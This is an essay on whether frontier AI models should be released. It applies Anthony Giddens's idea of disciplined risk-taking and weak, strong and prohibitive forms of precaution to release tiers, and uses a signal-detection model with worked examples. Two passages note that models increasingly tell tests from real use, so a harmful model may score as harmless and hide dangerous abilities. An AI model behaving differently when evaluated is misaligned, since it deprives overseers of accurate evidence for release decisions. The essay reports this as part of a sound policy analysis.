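# Giddens's disciplined risk-taking and precautionary restraint in decisions to release frontier AI models

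## What a release decision involves and what precaution asks of it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write prose and computer code, answer scientific questions and operate a computer, whereas earlier systems usually did one job. After training a frontier model, a company must decide whether anyone else may use it, and on what terms. Timing is much of the difficulty. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, in which models improve quickly but evidence about their risks comes in slowly. Acting early may therefore entrench measures that do not work, while acting late may leave society open to serious harm.

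Precautionary restraint means limiting or delaying an activity that may cause serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens argued in the 1990s that societies living with "manufactured risk", the risk that human progress itself creates, should discipline their risk-taking rather than try to avoid risk, because taking risks also drives innovation. He made this argument before frontier models existed, so applying disciplined risk-taking to their release extends his work. Here it means taking the risk for its benefits while limiting it, watching it and holding someone responsible for it. The question at each step of a release is whether the two approaches require different conduct from a developer or only give different reasons for the same conduct.

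### The forms of release

Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Whoever holds the weights can run and change the model, while everyone else can use it only through a holder. Forms of release differ mainly in who holds the weights.

In the least exposed form, internal deployment, only the company that built the model uses it, and the newest systems often start this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal deployment than about how they decide on public release, and cites researchers who suspect that companies may largely lack internal rules for it. Keeping a model in-house also leaves some exposure, since thieves could take the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed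 public case of such theft as of December 2025, but judged that current security may not hold against the most sophisticated attackers.

The next stage is release to selected partners. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new Claude Mythos Preview from the general public and gave it to a consortium of technology companies under the name Project Glasswing, as InfoQ reported in *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). The model was good at finding software flaws, which helps attackers as well as defenders. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, hosts the model for an approved list of organisations. It explained in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) that companies and volunteers who maintain critical software would have a chance to strengthen that software first. By June Anthropic was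 widening the project to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries, all of which had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

Hosted public access opens the model to ordinary customers while the weights stay on servers that the developer controls or contracts for. Users send requests through an application or a programming interface, and some developers also let them fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples. The developer can add safeguards such as filters, refusals and identity checks, and can vary them by user. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, a third-party guide from mythos.one, reports that Anthropic describes its public Claude Fable 5.1 and its restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model. The public version declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to other models, while the restricted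 version relaxes those limits for vetted defenders and researchers.

The most exposed form of release is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can copy, change and run the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that open weights broaden access and let users adapt the model and run it locally, but the developer can no longer withdraw access or monitor use. Safeguards become much easier to remove. Even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Releasing weights is also irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. Websites that host the files can delete them, which stops casual users but not a determined person who has kept a copy.

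The benefits of open weights come from the same loss of control. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and developers can adapt the model to languages that large companies neglect. The choice also concerns highly capable models. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk.

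There are finer gradations than these four. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) traces the idea to the researcher Irene Solaiman, who described release as a gradient on which every point trades some control for some openness. A release therefore involves several decisions that a developer can make separately: who gets access, what they get, when they get it, and how far the developer could undo the step afterwards. A developer might give the full model to a few hundred security teams this month and a restricted version to everyone in the autumn, and never publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes applying the same idea to open-weight release, with tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety.

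Events in June 2026 show that the parts of a release decision can be settled differently, so that a plain "yes" or "no" would not describe the outcome. They also show that the developer does not always decide alone. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes two cases. OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers whom the US government had approved, and called this a temporary step towards wider availability within weeks. Anthropic had taken two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline days after unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government then let Mythos 5 return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

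Anthropic could take its models offline because they were hosted, but doing so only partly reverses a release. Switching off a hosted model ends further use but does not undo what people have already done with it. Other developers may also have trained their own models on its outputs, a technique known as distillation, and those models stay in use.

### Precaution in three strengths

The precautionary principle developed in environmental law and has no agreed version. The OECD's *The precautionary principle* cites academic work that found at least 19 definitions. Three of them cover most of the range. Their texts concern the environment and human health and mostly address governments, so they apply only by analogy to a company with a finished model. Suppose a developer's tests suggest, but do not prove, that its new model could help criminals break into computer networks.

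Weak precaution has its standard wording in Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). When an activity threatens serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite scientific uncertainty as "a reason for postponing cost-effective measures" against it. The principle does not assign the burden of proof, and it covers only cost-effective measures. If a filter or a period of partner-only access met that condition, the developer in the example could not skip it on the ground that nobody has yet shown a real attack, but it could still release the model.

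This leaves much open, above all how much evidence makes a "threat". The European Commission tried to clarify some of this in a 2000 Communication. According to the OECD's summary, the Communication said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, should not aim at zero risk, and should rest on a study of the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. They should also stay open to review as data come in and make clear who must produce the missing evidence. Critics replied that the Communication still did not specify the minimum evidence needed to trigger the principle. A UNESCO commission, which the OECD also cites, ruled out simply waiting to see what happens but accepted waiting with continued monitoring and assessment. On that reading, a gradual release under close observation could count as a precautionary measure, which brings weak precaution quite close to what disciplined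 risk-taking would recommend.

Strong precaution comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity raises threats of harm, even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and it assigns the burden of proof to "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and the statement does not mention costs. It also calls for a study of all the alternatives, including no action, and for an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected. Costs might be considered at that stage, but the text leaves this unclear.

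Under this rule the developer would have to make the case before release that its model is safe, rather than leave critics to show afterward that it is dangerous. It would also have to show that case to people outside the company and compare the release it wants with narrower ones and with no release. The closest current practice is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to deploy in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues report that a few developers have begun to write safety cases for some risks, though methods remain immature. The Wingspread text does not set a standard of proof, so it is unclear whether showing that harm is unlikely would be enough, and in practice much would depend on who judges.

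The third form supplies the missing standard by forbidding an activity until science shows that it will cause no damage. As under strong precaution, the proponent bears the burden of proof, but the proof must now be complete, a higher standard than in a criminal court. Costs are irrelevant, because no benefit, however large, can make up for remaining doubt. The UN General Assembly came close to this position in its 1982 World Charter for Nature, which declared of projects likely to pose a significant risk to nature that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". The Charter is somewhat milder, since proponents must show that expected benefits outweigh potential damage, and so benefits can count once the effects are understood.

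It is hard to see how any frontier model could pass the prohibitive test. People use general-purpose models in ways their makers never tried. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before deployment. A safety case cannot rule out risks that nobody has thought of. The developer would therefore have to withhold the model indefinitely and, if it applied the test consistently, stop its own staff from using it too. The test would also block a release like Project Glasswing, whose stated purpose was to let defenders repair software before it was attacked. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's complaint that precaution can have a "paralysing effect". This complaint fits the prohibitive version well and the Rio version rather poorly.

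### Two rules in favour of innovation

Opponents of precaution have offered principles of their own. In 2013 the European Risk Forum, an industry group, proposed the "innovation principle" in an open letter to the presidents of the EU institutions. Under this principle, officials considering a policy or regulation should assess and address its effect on innovation as a source of jobs and growth. The OECD notes that the innovation principle, unlike the precautionary principle, is not anchored in law, although the European Commission has taken up a version of it as a policy tool.

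On a modest reading, the innovation principle only requires lawmakers to count the benefits that would be lost under a restriction. That is compatible with the Rio wording, since nobody can call a measure cost-effective without knowing its costs. The two conflict if "address" means that officials must prevent every loss to innovation. On either reading, the principle applies to people who write rules and gives no guidance to a developer deciding who should get a model next week.

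Permissionless innovation goes further. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer defines it as the view that experiments with new technologies and business models should generally be allowed by default. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that anyone who wants to restrict AI should bear the burden of proof, and that the law should deal with most harms afterwards, through lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection. His main argument is that people learn how a technology fails, and how to fix it, by using it. A rule that forbids use until everything is known prevents that learning, and can even miss real dangers that show up only in practice.

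The argument is strongest against the prohibitive form, and Thierer describes precaution in nearly those terms, as a demand for proof that an innovation will cause no theoretical harm. It is weaker against a requirement to add affordable safeguards. It also depends on mistakes being correctable, which is more plausible for a hosted model than for published weights. Thierer himself makes a similar exception. He accepts the most extreme controls where harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb", and gives autonomous weapons as an example. However, his exception covers irreversible harms, and a release can be irreversible without causing one.

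Disciplined risk-taking shares Thierer's premise that a society that refuses risk also gives up the benefits of taking it. But under disciplined risk-taking, the developer would limit and monitor the risk from the start, and someone would already be answerable for the result, whereas Thierer would leave most of that to the courts after something has gone wrong. Disciplined risk-taking is also more demanding than the innovation principle because it applies to those who take risks as well as those who regulate them.

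## What Giddens argued about risk and responsibility

The idea of disciplined risk-taking comes from *Runaway World* (Giddens, 1999), though Giddens never set it out as a procedure. He explained the reasoning behind it more fully in *Risk and Responsibility* (Giddens, 1999), the text of a law lecture he gave at the London School of Economics in 1998. He argued there that science and technology now reach so far into ordinary life that everyone has to make decisions about dangers nobody fully understands. His opening examples were mad cow disease, the troubles of the Lloyd's insurance market, global warming, red wine and falling sperm counts.

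### Risks without a record

Giddens separated risk from hazard. People in the Middle Ages lived with plagues and bad harvests, but he thought they had no notion of risk, because they took such dangers as given, sent by God or part of the world. The notion arises when people try to control the future. He thought Western explorers first used it, for voyages into unknown waters. In a "risk society", a term he took from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, people worry more about the future because more of it depends on what they decide. Such a society therefore need not be more dangerous than earlier ones.

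Giddens used "external risk" to mean risk that strikes individuals unexpectedly, but often enough across a population for insurers to predict it. Private insurance and the welfare state both developed on that basis, with the welfare state treating sickness and unemployment as accidents of fate. Manufactured risk comes above all from science and technology, and we have very little historical experience of it. People often do not know what the risks are, let alone how likely they are. More research does not reliably help, since Giddens thought that science creates as many uncertainties as it removes.

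Giddens compared the risk of a car journey with that of mad cow disease in *The Second Globalization Debate* (2000), an interview with the website Edge. An insurer can work out the risk of a car journey from past accidents, but it might take 10 or 15 years, or longer, to learn whether an epidemic of mad cow disease was building up.

The comparison also exposes a weakness in Giddens's definition, which conflates where a risk comes from with how much anyone knows about it. Car accidents are manufactured in the sense that cars are a product of technology, but insurers can calculate the risk because they have a long record of claims, which they lacked for mad cow disease. Only the lack of knowledge stops an insurer from pricing a risk. Each new frontier model may do things that its predecessors could not, so the record of earlier releases covers only part of what might go wrong. To that extent,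 the risk is manufactured in Giddens's full sense. But if developers monitor what happens after release, some of it should become calculable, as the risk of car accidents did.

### Scaremongering and cover-ups

When nobody can calculate a risk, nobody can tell in advance whether a warning is justified. Giddens thought this had changed the moral climate of politics. Anyone who takes a risk seriously has to make a fuss about it, or people will not believe it is real. If the harm does not appear, the public accuses them of scaremongering. If officials wrongly judge the risk to be small and carry on as before, the public accuses them of a cover-up.

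Giddens used AIDS to show how a successful warning can look like a false alarm. If governments publicise the dangers of unsafe sex, people change their behaviour, and the disease spreads much less than experts predicted, the public will ask why the government frightened everyone, even though the campaign may have worked. Giddens concluded that scaremongering may sometimes be necessary to reduce a risk, and that its success will make it seem unjustified.

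His example of the second was bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease of cattle. The British government cited its scientists and told the public that eating beef carried little risk. When Giddens gave the lecture, he still didn't know what the eventual effect on people would be, but he reported estimates that the crisis had cost the British economy £6 billion or more. In the Edge interview, he recalled that the minister John Gummer had got his children to eat hamburgers on television to show that British beef was safe. He called the government's position a serious mistake, and thought Tony Blair had almost repeated it when he seemed to say that genetically modified foods were known to be safe. The fault in both cases was claiming knowledge that nobody had, and this would have been a fault even if beef had turned out to be harmless.

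A developer with a finished frontier model can run into either problem. If it withholds the model and no attacks follow, it cannot easily show that withholding the model prevented them. If it announces that the model is safe, it is in the same position as Gummer when he declared British beef safe.

Giddens saw no way out of the dilemma, but he thought public debate could soften it. He said in the lecture that technological change lies "completely outside the democratic system" and that a public dialogue about it might have prevented the BSE debacle. He reasoned that lay people and politicians cannot simply defer to experts who disagree with one another. The claim about BSE is a doubtful conjecture, since people debating the disease early on would have known as little about its effects as the ministers did. Debate could more plausibly have made it harder for a minister to claim certainty.

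### The case for boldness

People mostly use the word "risk" for things they want to avoid, but Giddens pointed out that they also admire successful risk-takers in exploration, business or mountaineering, and that risk is "an energising principle" in financial markets. He complained that writers on environmental risk and writers on financial risk ignored each other. Beck's *Risk Society* and Peter Bernstein's *Against the Gods*, which he considered two of the most influential books on risk of the preceding decade, do not mention each other. In the Edge interview, Giddens went further and said that "science is about boldness". He added that it is difficult to find the right balance between the two sides of risk when nobody knows in advance where an innovation will lead.

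Giddens spent only a few sentences of the lecture arguing against a general policy of caution. He said that staying close to nature or limiting innovation, as some people propose, cannot always be the right way to deal with manufactured risk, because the balance of benefits and dangers from scientific and technological advance is "imponderable". He concluded that societies may "quite often" need to be bold rather than cautious.

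The first half of this conclusion follows from the premise, but the second does not. If nobody can weigh an innovation's benefits against its dangers, we cannot assume that caution is safer or that boldness is more fruitful. Giddens would need a further premise to favour boldness. He might say that innovation has mostly turned out well so far, but he defines manufactured risk as the kind for which experience is a poor guide. Or he might say that a society can correct rash decisions more easily than timid ones. That is sometimes true, but he does not make the argument, and one of his own examples counts against it. Doctors once recommended smoking as a way to relax, when no one knew what harm was building up.

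He also gives too little evidence for his claims about the benefits of taking risks. The lecture does not compare bolder countries or industries with more cautious ones, or estimate the losses from excessive caution. Admiration for successful risk-takers is weak evidence because it leaves out those who failed. Near the start of the lecture, Giddens himself discusses one who failed, Nick Leeson, the trader at the centre of the collapse of Barings Bank.

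Giddens argued that a good welfare system should help people take risks responsibly, for instance by leaving benefits for a job. Someone who does this mainly risks their own income, and keeps the wage if the job works out. When a company releases a frontier AI model, it collects the revenue, while much of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision. The BSE crisis is a closer parallel, because producers and ministers made the decisions and the public ate the beef, but Giddens thought the authorities had failed in that case.

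Perhaps Giddens is making a more modest claim. He hedges with "may" and "quite often", which fits a writer who wants to remove a presumption in favour of caution without replacing it with the opposite one. On that reading, he claims less than Thierer, who would allow new technologies by default. Giddens leaves a developer with no default, so his position has to depend on how people take risks and who answers for them.

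### Organised irresponsibility and the concession to precaution

Giddens linked risk and responsibility because both presuppose that someone makes a decision. He distinguished several senses in which a person may be responsible, such as being the author of an event, acting in an ethical or accountable way, or being under an obligation or liable for damage. With manufactured risk, a person can be responsible in one sense but not another. People and organisations create risks, and so are their authors, but nobody in particular has to account for them, which Beck called "organised irresponsibility". It then becomes unclear who decides how harmful a product is, what counts as sufficient proof when experts disagree, and who should settle compensation.

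Giddens thought that where a society has no effective way to deal with organised irresponsibility, blame can turn up everywhere and people may have to pay for harm they did not cause. For example, a householder may be liable because a visitor slips on the garden path. He linked the growth of litigation to manufactured uncertainty, so his argument gives little support to leaving the harms of a new technology mainly to later lawsuits.

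This concern with responsibility led him to make a concession to precaution. He described the precautionary principle, "at its simplest", as the view that people should act on environmental problems even though the science is uncertain, and gave acid rain as an example. Several continental countries started programmes against it in the 1980s, while Britain cited the lack of conclusive evidence as a reason to do nothing. This version of the principle is close to the weak form in the Rio Declaration. But his objection is to staying close to nature and limiting innovation, which is a different and more sweeping policy. Giddens gives no reason why the imponderable balance of benefits and dangers should count against an affordable filter on a model.

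He then allowed that variations on the principle can be "a significant way of reintroducing responsibility". One variation is for firms to think through the whole life of a product before they put it on the market. His example was Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation. He said the company that put it up had not adequately considered how to dispose of it with reasonable safety. Unlike a ban, this kind of precaution lets a firm go ahead, but the firm must first plan how the project will end. This is probably the clearest point in the lecture where precaution and disciplined risk-taking require the same conduct.

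### Risks that could end a civilisation

Climate change tested Giddens's views against a much larger danger. In *The Politics of Climate Change* (Giddens, 2011), the second edition of a 2009 book, he called unchecked warming an existential threat to civilisation. He also named "Giddens's paradox". Because the dangers of warming are not visible in daily life, many people will do nothing about them, but if they wait until they can see them, it will be too late. Most of the greenhouse gases will stay in the atmosphere for centuries, and he knew of no way to remove them.

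That is an argument for acting before harm appears, as the Rio wording also requires. Yet in the same introduction Giddens rejects the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean "Don't interfere with nature". Hamilton (2012), in *Theories of Climate Change*, objected that the principle does not mean this, and the texts of the principle support his objection. Giddens rejects a stronger principle than weak precaution, but on climate he recommends much of what weak precaution requires.

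Giddens proposed replacing the precautionary principle with what is now usually called the percentage principle. In *Book of the week*, a review of the first edition, Gamble (2009) reports that Giddens thought the precautionary principle deeply flawed because it can justify radically opposed courses of action. For example, it can be used to oppose new nuclear power stations because of radiation or to support them because of global warming. The percentage principle holds that every course of action, including inaction, carries risks, and that the best choice under uncertainty depends on analysing the scale of each risk. For Giddens, this meant accepting new nuclear power stations.

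The principle seems sensible as a rule for comparing options, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier lecture, because manufactured risk is supposed to lack percentages. Giddens partly acknowledged the problem in the 2011 edition, where he wrote that people can often assign probabilities to future events but that in many contexts their knowledge is "stretched thin". In those contexts the principle amounts to advice to compare all the options and be honest about the gaps. A developer could still use that advice, which would mean comparing the dangers of releasing a model with the dangers of withholding it, such as leaving software flaws for attackers to find first.

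Critics found Giddens's own comparison of risks too reassuring. He had written that concentrating on worst cases is rarely the best way to deal with risks, because it provokes exaggerated reactions that paralyse policy. The ecological economist Brian Davey replied with simple arithmetic in openDemocracy's *Climate Change*. A common way to assess a danger is to multiply its probability by the scale of the harm. A 50% chance of two deaths then gives an expected loss of one life, while a 1% chance of 100,000 deaths gives an expected loss of 1,000. The expected loss from the unlikely disaster is a thousand times greater, so anyone who sets worst cases aside may leave out most of the risk. For an unprecedented harm, however, the result can depend almost entirely on a guessed probability.

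Hamilton's criticism was more political. He argued that Giddens placed scientists who warned of extreme change at one end of a range and "sceptics" at the other, then took a reasonable-looking position in between, which made an unprecedented threat look like a familiar one that ordinary politics could handle. Some of this criticism seems too strong. In an earlier policy paper, *The politics of climate change* (Giddens, 2008), Giddens had written that the "radicals" certainly deserved a hearing, because if they were right the future was threatening even in the short term. But Hamilton's general point also applies to disputes about AI. Whether a middle position is reasonable depends on the two ends that define it, and "disciplined" risk-taking can sound moderate however large the risk is.

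In later lectures Giddens moved closer to his critics. He spoke of a world that had gone "off the edge of history", where the past no longer prepares people for the dangers they face. Global Policy's short summary of the version he gave at Durham lists population growth, pandemics, nuclear conflict and climate change as risks that could end civilisation. On climate change in particular, it reports him as arguing that people must anticipate and prevent the danger despite relatively little evidence and without history as a guide. The Lecture List's announcement of another version, *Off the edge of history*, describes the future as "in some ways" imponderable. In 1998 Giddens had treated an imponderable future as a reason for boldness, but at Durham he called for prevention despite the same ignorance.

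Whether extreme AI risks belong under this exception depends on why Giddens included climate change. His reasons were that warming threatens civilisation, that people cannot reverse it, and that proof will arrive too late to be useful. None of these is specific to the climate. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help could meet all three, and pandemics are already on his list. It would be odd to call for prevention of climate change but boldness about AI risks that threaten civilisation in the same way.

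On climate, Giddens never had to choose between prevention and innovation, because he thought that preventing dangerous warming would take more science and technology. But a decision to withhold a model may force that choice, and he does not say in his writings which should take priority. He is probably best read as putting restraint before boldness where the harm would be both irreversible and large enough to threaten civilisation, since otherwise the paradox would lose its point. This narrow exception would not cover fraud or most of the cyberattacks that a new model might make easier.

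### What he has said about AI

Giddens has been a Labour member of the House of Lords since 2004 and sat on its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017–18. His own statements suggest that he would not readily apply the exception to AI, if at all. Giddens (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, agreed with the committee that progress in deep learning, the method behind current AI, was not progress towards general AI, by which he meant AI that mimics or surpasses human intelligence. He thought there were "good logical reasons" why general AI would never happen, but did not say what they were. The frontier models of 2026 are far more general than the game-playing program he discussed in that speech.

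Five years later he was less definite. In *Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Giddens (2023) told the Lords that he did "not wholly agree" with the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others who regarded generative AI as an existential threat. His reason was that science depends on social institutions, which machines cannot simply replace. This may be a reason to doubt that machines will take over science, but it does little to answer the worry about catastrophe, because a model could help someone misuse scientific discoveries without replacing the institutions that made them. Slight evidence pointing the other way comes from the chair of the London Futurists, a discussion group, who heard Giddens lecture in 2013 and titled his account *The world's most eminent sociologist highlights the technological singularity*, referring to the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence surpasses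 human intelligence.

Giddens has been consistently wary of less extreme dangers. In *A Magna Carta for the digital age*, an article about the committee's work, he contrasted Silicon Valley's "move fast and break things" with a new phase in which the state would have to return. He wanted to preserve "dynamism and innovation", but not to let AI "rush willy-nilly through our lives". The committee's proposed charter would have AI serve the common good and respect privacy, and would never give it autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. Giddens presented this last clause with approval, though it prohibits such power outright, without weighing the benefits.

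Giddens also worried about accountability. In *Algorithms*, Giddens (2020) asked how anyone could achieve it for systems whose reasoning is opaque but which have become part of everyday life, and called this one of the great dilemmas of the time. In April 2018 he told the Lords that AI was important to future innovation but "stuffed with risks and dangers", and that he was deeply sceptical of forecasts that it would raise productivity. He said the digital revolution had so far coincided with declining productivity. This scepticism matters for his general argument because disciplined risk-taking justifies a risk by its benefits, and he would not simply assume the benefits of AI.

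Giddens does not discuss when a company should release a model in any of these statements, but they show that he would be unlikely to support release by default. In 2023 he backed the aim of balancing opportunity against risk, which he attributed to both the EU and the British government, but warned that the pace of innovation would make this very difficult. He also asked the government for a far more extensive debate.

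### Five requirements for a release

The requirements below are based on Giddens's work, but he did not write them as a list or apply them to frontier models. He addressed several of them to governments, and this report extends those to companies. None of the requirements specifies how much risk is too much.

1. State benefit and danger together. Giddens objected to discussions of risk that dealt with only one of its sides, and the percentage principle requires a comparison of all the options. A developer would therefore say what it expects people to gain from a model as well as what could go wrong, and would do the same for a narrower release and for holding the model back.

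2. Plan the whole life of the product before release. This comes from Brent Spar, and Giddens himself presented it as a variant of precaution. For a model it means deciding in advance how access could end and what would remain in circulation afterwards.

3. Watch and revise. In the lecture Giddens regretted that society had no institutions for monitoring technological change. A decade later Giddens wrote that political leaders have an obligation to follow the debate on climate change and assess new findings "on a continuing basis". A developer under the same obligation would treat its first decision as provisional and keep the means to change it.

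4. Debate the risk in public. The developer would have to tell outsiders enough for them to disagree with it, including what its tests could not settle. The BSE episode is the warning here: an assurance of safety that goes beyond the evidence does damage of its own.

5. Name who is responsible. Organised irresponsibility arises when many people help to create a risk and none of them has to account for it. Since Giddens ties responsibility to decisions, the time to name someone is when the developer decides to release the model, before anyone knows whether there will be harm to answer for.

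## Deciding whether to withhold, wait or release

Giddens's five requirements cover how a developer can take a risk responsibly, but not whether to take it. Someone must still decide, on incomplete evidence, whether to release a finished model. A developer can err by withholding a model that would have done no serious harm, which deprives people of its benefits, or by releasing one that turns out to be harmful. A more cautious developer will release fewer harmful models but withhold more harmless ones. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how bad each error would be and how well tests can distinguish harmful models from harmless ones.

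### Setting a cutoff

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) modelled this choice with signal detection theory, the statistics of telling signal from noise. A test scores each new product on how dangerous it looks. Harmful products score higher on average than harmless ones, but the scores overlap, so no cutoff separates the two groups perfectly. The regulator stops every product that scores above the cutoff and allows the rest. Kaivanto had regulators in mind, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model faces much the same problem.

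The best cutoff depends partly on discriminability, which is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless products divided by the spread of scores within each group. At zero, the test is no better than tossing a coin. The cutoff also depends on the base rate, which is the share of products that are harmful, and on the loss from each type of error. The loss from a wrong refusal is the difference in value between allowing a harmless product and refusing it, and the loss from a wrong release is the difference in value between refusing a harmful product and allowing it.

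Kaivanto chooses the cutoff that minimises the expected cost of errors. Suppose that scores in both groups follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a spread of 1, and that harmless models score 0 on average. His formula then comes to:

cutoff = d/2 + [ln((1 − p)/p) − ln R] / d

Here d is discriminability, p is the base rate, R is how many times worse a wrong release is than a wrong refusal, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the two errors are equally bad and half of all models are harmful, both logarithms are zero and the cutoff lies halfway between the two averages. As wrong releases become worse relative to wrong refusals, or harmful models become more common, the cutoff moves down and the developer withholds more models.

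When wrongly releasing a product would be harmful enough, the cutoff falls so low that almost no test score would get it through. The regulator should then stop the product at once rather than wait for the test, despite the scientific uncertainty, which is how Kaivanto interprets weak precaution. His version of a weak innovation principle applies when wrongly refusing a product would be so harmful that almost no score would block it, and the regulator should let it proceed at once. In cases between these two, a score could change the decision, so the regulator should wait and monitor.

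On this account, the two weak principles are compatible because they apply at different cost ratios, but the stronger versions conflict. Kaivanto thinks supporters of the stronger versions treat one kind of error as infinitely bad, so that no finite benefit can outweigh it.

Kaivanto also suggests why a precautionary principle is needed. By convention, many scientists report an effect only if chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, regardless of the consequences of a mistake. Policymakers, however, have to consider those consequences. He calls the principle a "patch" for this mismatch, and thinks scientists and officials would not need it if they reasoned with full probabilities and explicitly weighed the consequences of mistakes.

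### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, 5% of new frontier models would do serious harm if released, the average test scores of harmful and harmless models are one standard deviation apart, and a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The cutoff is then 1.16 standard deviations below the average score of a harmless model. The developer withholds 98% of harmful models, but also 88% of harmless ones. It withholds a model even when the score is about five times as likely to have come from a harmless model as from a harmful one.

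Another developer uses the same test and the same base rate but thinks that wrongly releasing a model is only 10 times as bad as wrongly withholding one. Its cutoff is 1.14, and it withholds 13% of harmless models and 44% of harmful ones. If each developer had 1,000 models to judge, 50 of them harmful, the cautious one would withhold 833 harmless models and release about one harmful model. The bolder one would withhold 120 harmless models and release 28 harmful ones. They might call each other reckless or paralysed, although they disagree only about how bad a wrong release is.

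The table adds a better test, with a separation of 3, and a useless one, with a separation of 0.

| Separation | Cost of a wrong release relative to a wrong refusal | Cutoff | Harmless models withheld | Harmful models withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | 10 | none | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | −1.16 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.14 | 13% | 44% |
| 3 | 100 | 0.95 | 17% | 98% |
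| 3 | 10 | 1.71 | 4% | 90% |

With the better test, the two developers behave fairly similarly, even though their cost ratios are unchanged. The cautious one can now release most harmless models, and the bolder one catches most harmful ones. With the useless test, the cautious developer withholds everything and the bolder one releases everything, because with 19 harmless models for each harmful one, the decision switches from release to withholding at a cost ratio of 19. Kaivanto similarly argues that people who do not believe the tests will treat discriminability as zero, and will demand a complete ban or complete freedom depending on which error they fear more.

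So better tests would reduce the conflict between precaution and boldness, and both sides ought to support funding them. Some conflict would remain because people disagree about how to weigh the harms of release against those of delay. Even with a separation of 3, the bolder developer releases five times as many harmful models as the cautious one. No test can determine how many blocked cyberattacks are worth a year's delay in some useful software, and Kaivanto admits that interest groups would fight over these values in practice.

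The formula's result also depends on which precaution the developer is considering. Withholding a model, delaying it and adding a filter have different costs if they turn out to be unnecessary, so Kaivanto insists on assessing each measure separately. In the example with a separation of 1, and with the tolerance from his illustrations, the zone for stopping at once begins at a cost ratio of roughly 440. If the ratio for withholding the model is 50, the developer should wait for the test before withholding it. But if a filter would prevent the same harm and its needless use would cost only a tenth as much, the ratio for the filter is 500, and the developer should add it at once, whatever the test might find.

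The least reliable input is the base rate, which has a very large effect on the cutoff. If one model in 1,000 were harmful instead of one in 20, the cautious developer with the weaker test would withhold fewer than 1% of harmless models instead of 88%, and only 4% of harmful ones. Nobody has a record that could settle which base rate is right for a model with new abilities, which is what Giddens meant by manufactured risk. Discriminability is doubtful too, because a harmful model that recognises the test may score like a harmless one. The formula is therefore more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for deciding what to do with a particular model.

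### Trials in a regulatory sandbox

Regulators already run trials that fit the middle zone. In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tests a new product in real conditions for a limited time, usually about six months, while a regulator watches and may relax some rules. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority popularised the term with a scheme for financial technology in 2016. Kaivanto cites a research database that listed 142 active sandboxes worldwide in 2024. The EU's AI Act of 2024 required each member state to have at least one for AI in operation by August 2026.

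Kaivanto uses his model to explain the appeal of small, short trials. A trial of this kind limits the damage a harmful product can do, which keeps the cost ratio out of the range that would justify stopping the product at once. Meanwhile, the regulator learns how the product works and how the firm makes money from it, so discriminability rises and the cost estimates improve. By the end of the trial, the regulator may be able to approve or stop the product with more confidence, or the firm may have changed it enough to remove the problem.

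A regulatory sandbox works only if somebody knows what the product is for. AI Airlock, which Britain's medicines regulator launched in 2024, takes only AI medical devices intended for the National Health Service, so officials can list the ways a device might hurt a patient. Kaivanto thinks nobody can make such a list for a general-purpose model. Some users will misuse it through carelessness, criminals will look for uses its developer never intended, and either group may combine it with other tools. Open weights also cross borders easily. Nobody can estimate the error costs without knowing the uses, so Kaivanto concludes that sandboxes suit specific applications of a general-purpose model but not the model itself.

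He shows only that his own formula cannot justify a sandbox for a general-purpose model, and he leaves open that some other theory might. A developer can learn a good deal from a limited trial without foreseeing every use. The more serious difficulty is that the trial may not limit the damage, because a single user could start something that spreads well beyond the participants.

### Sunstein's objection

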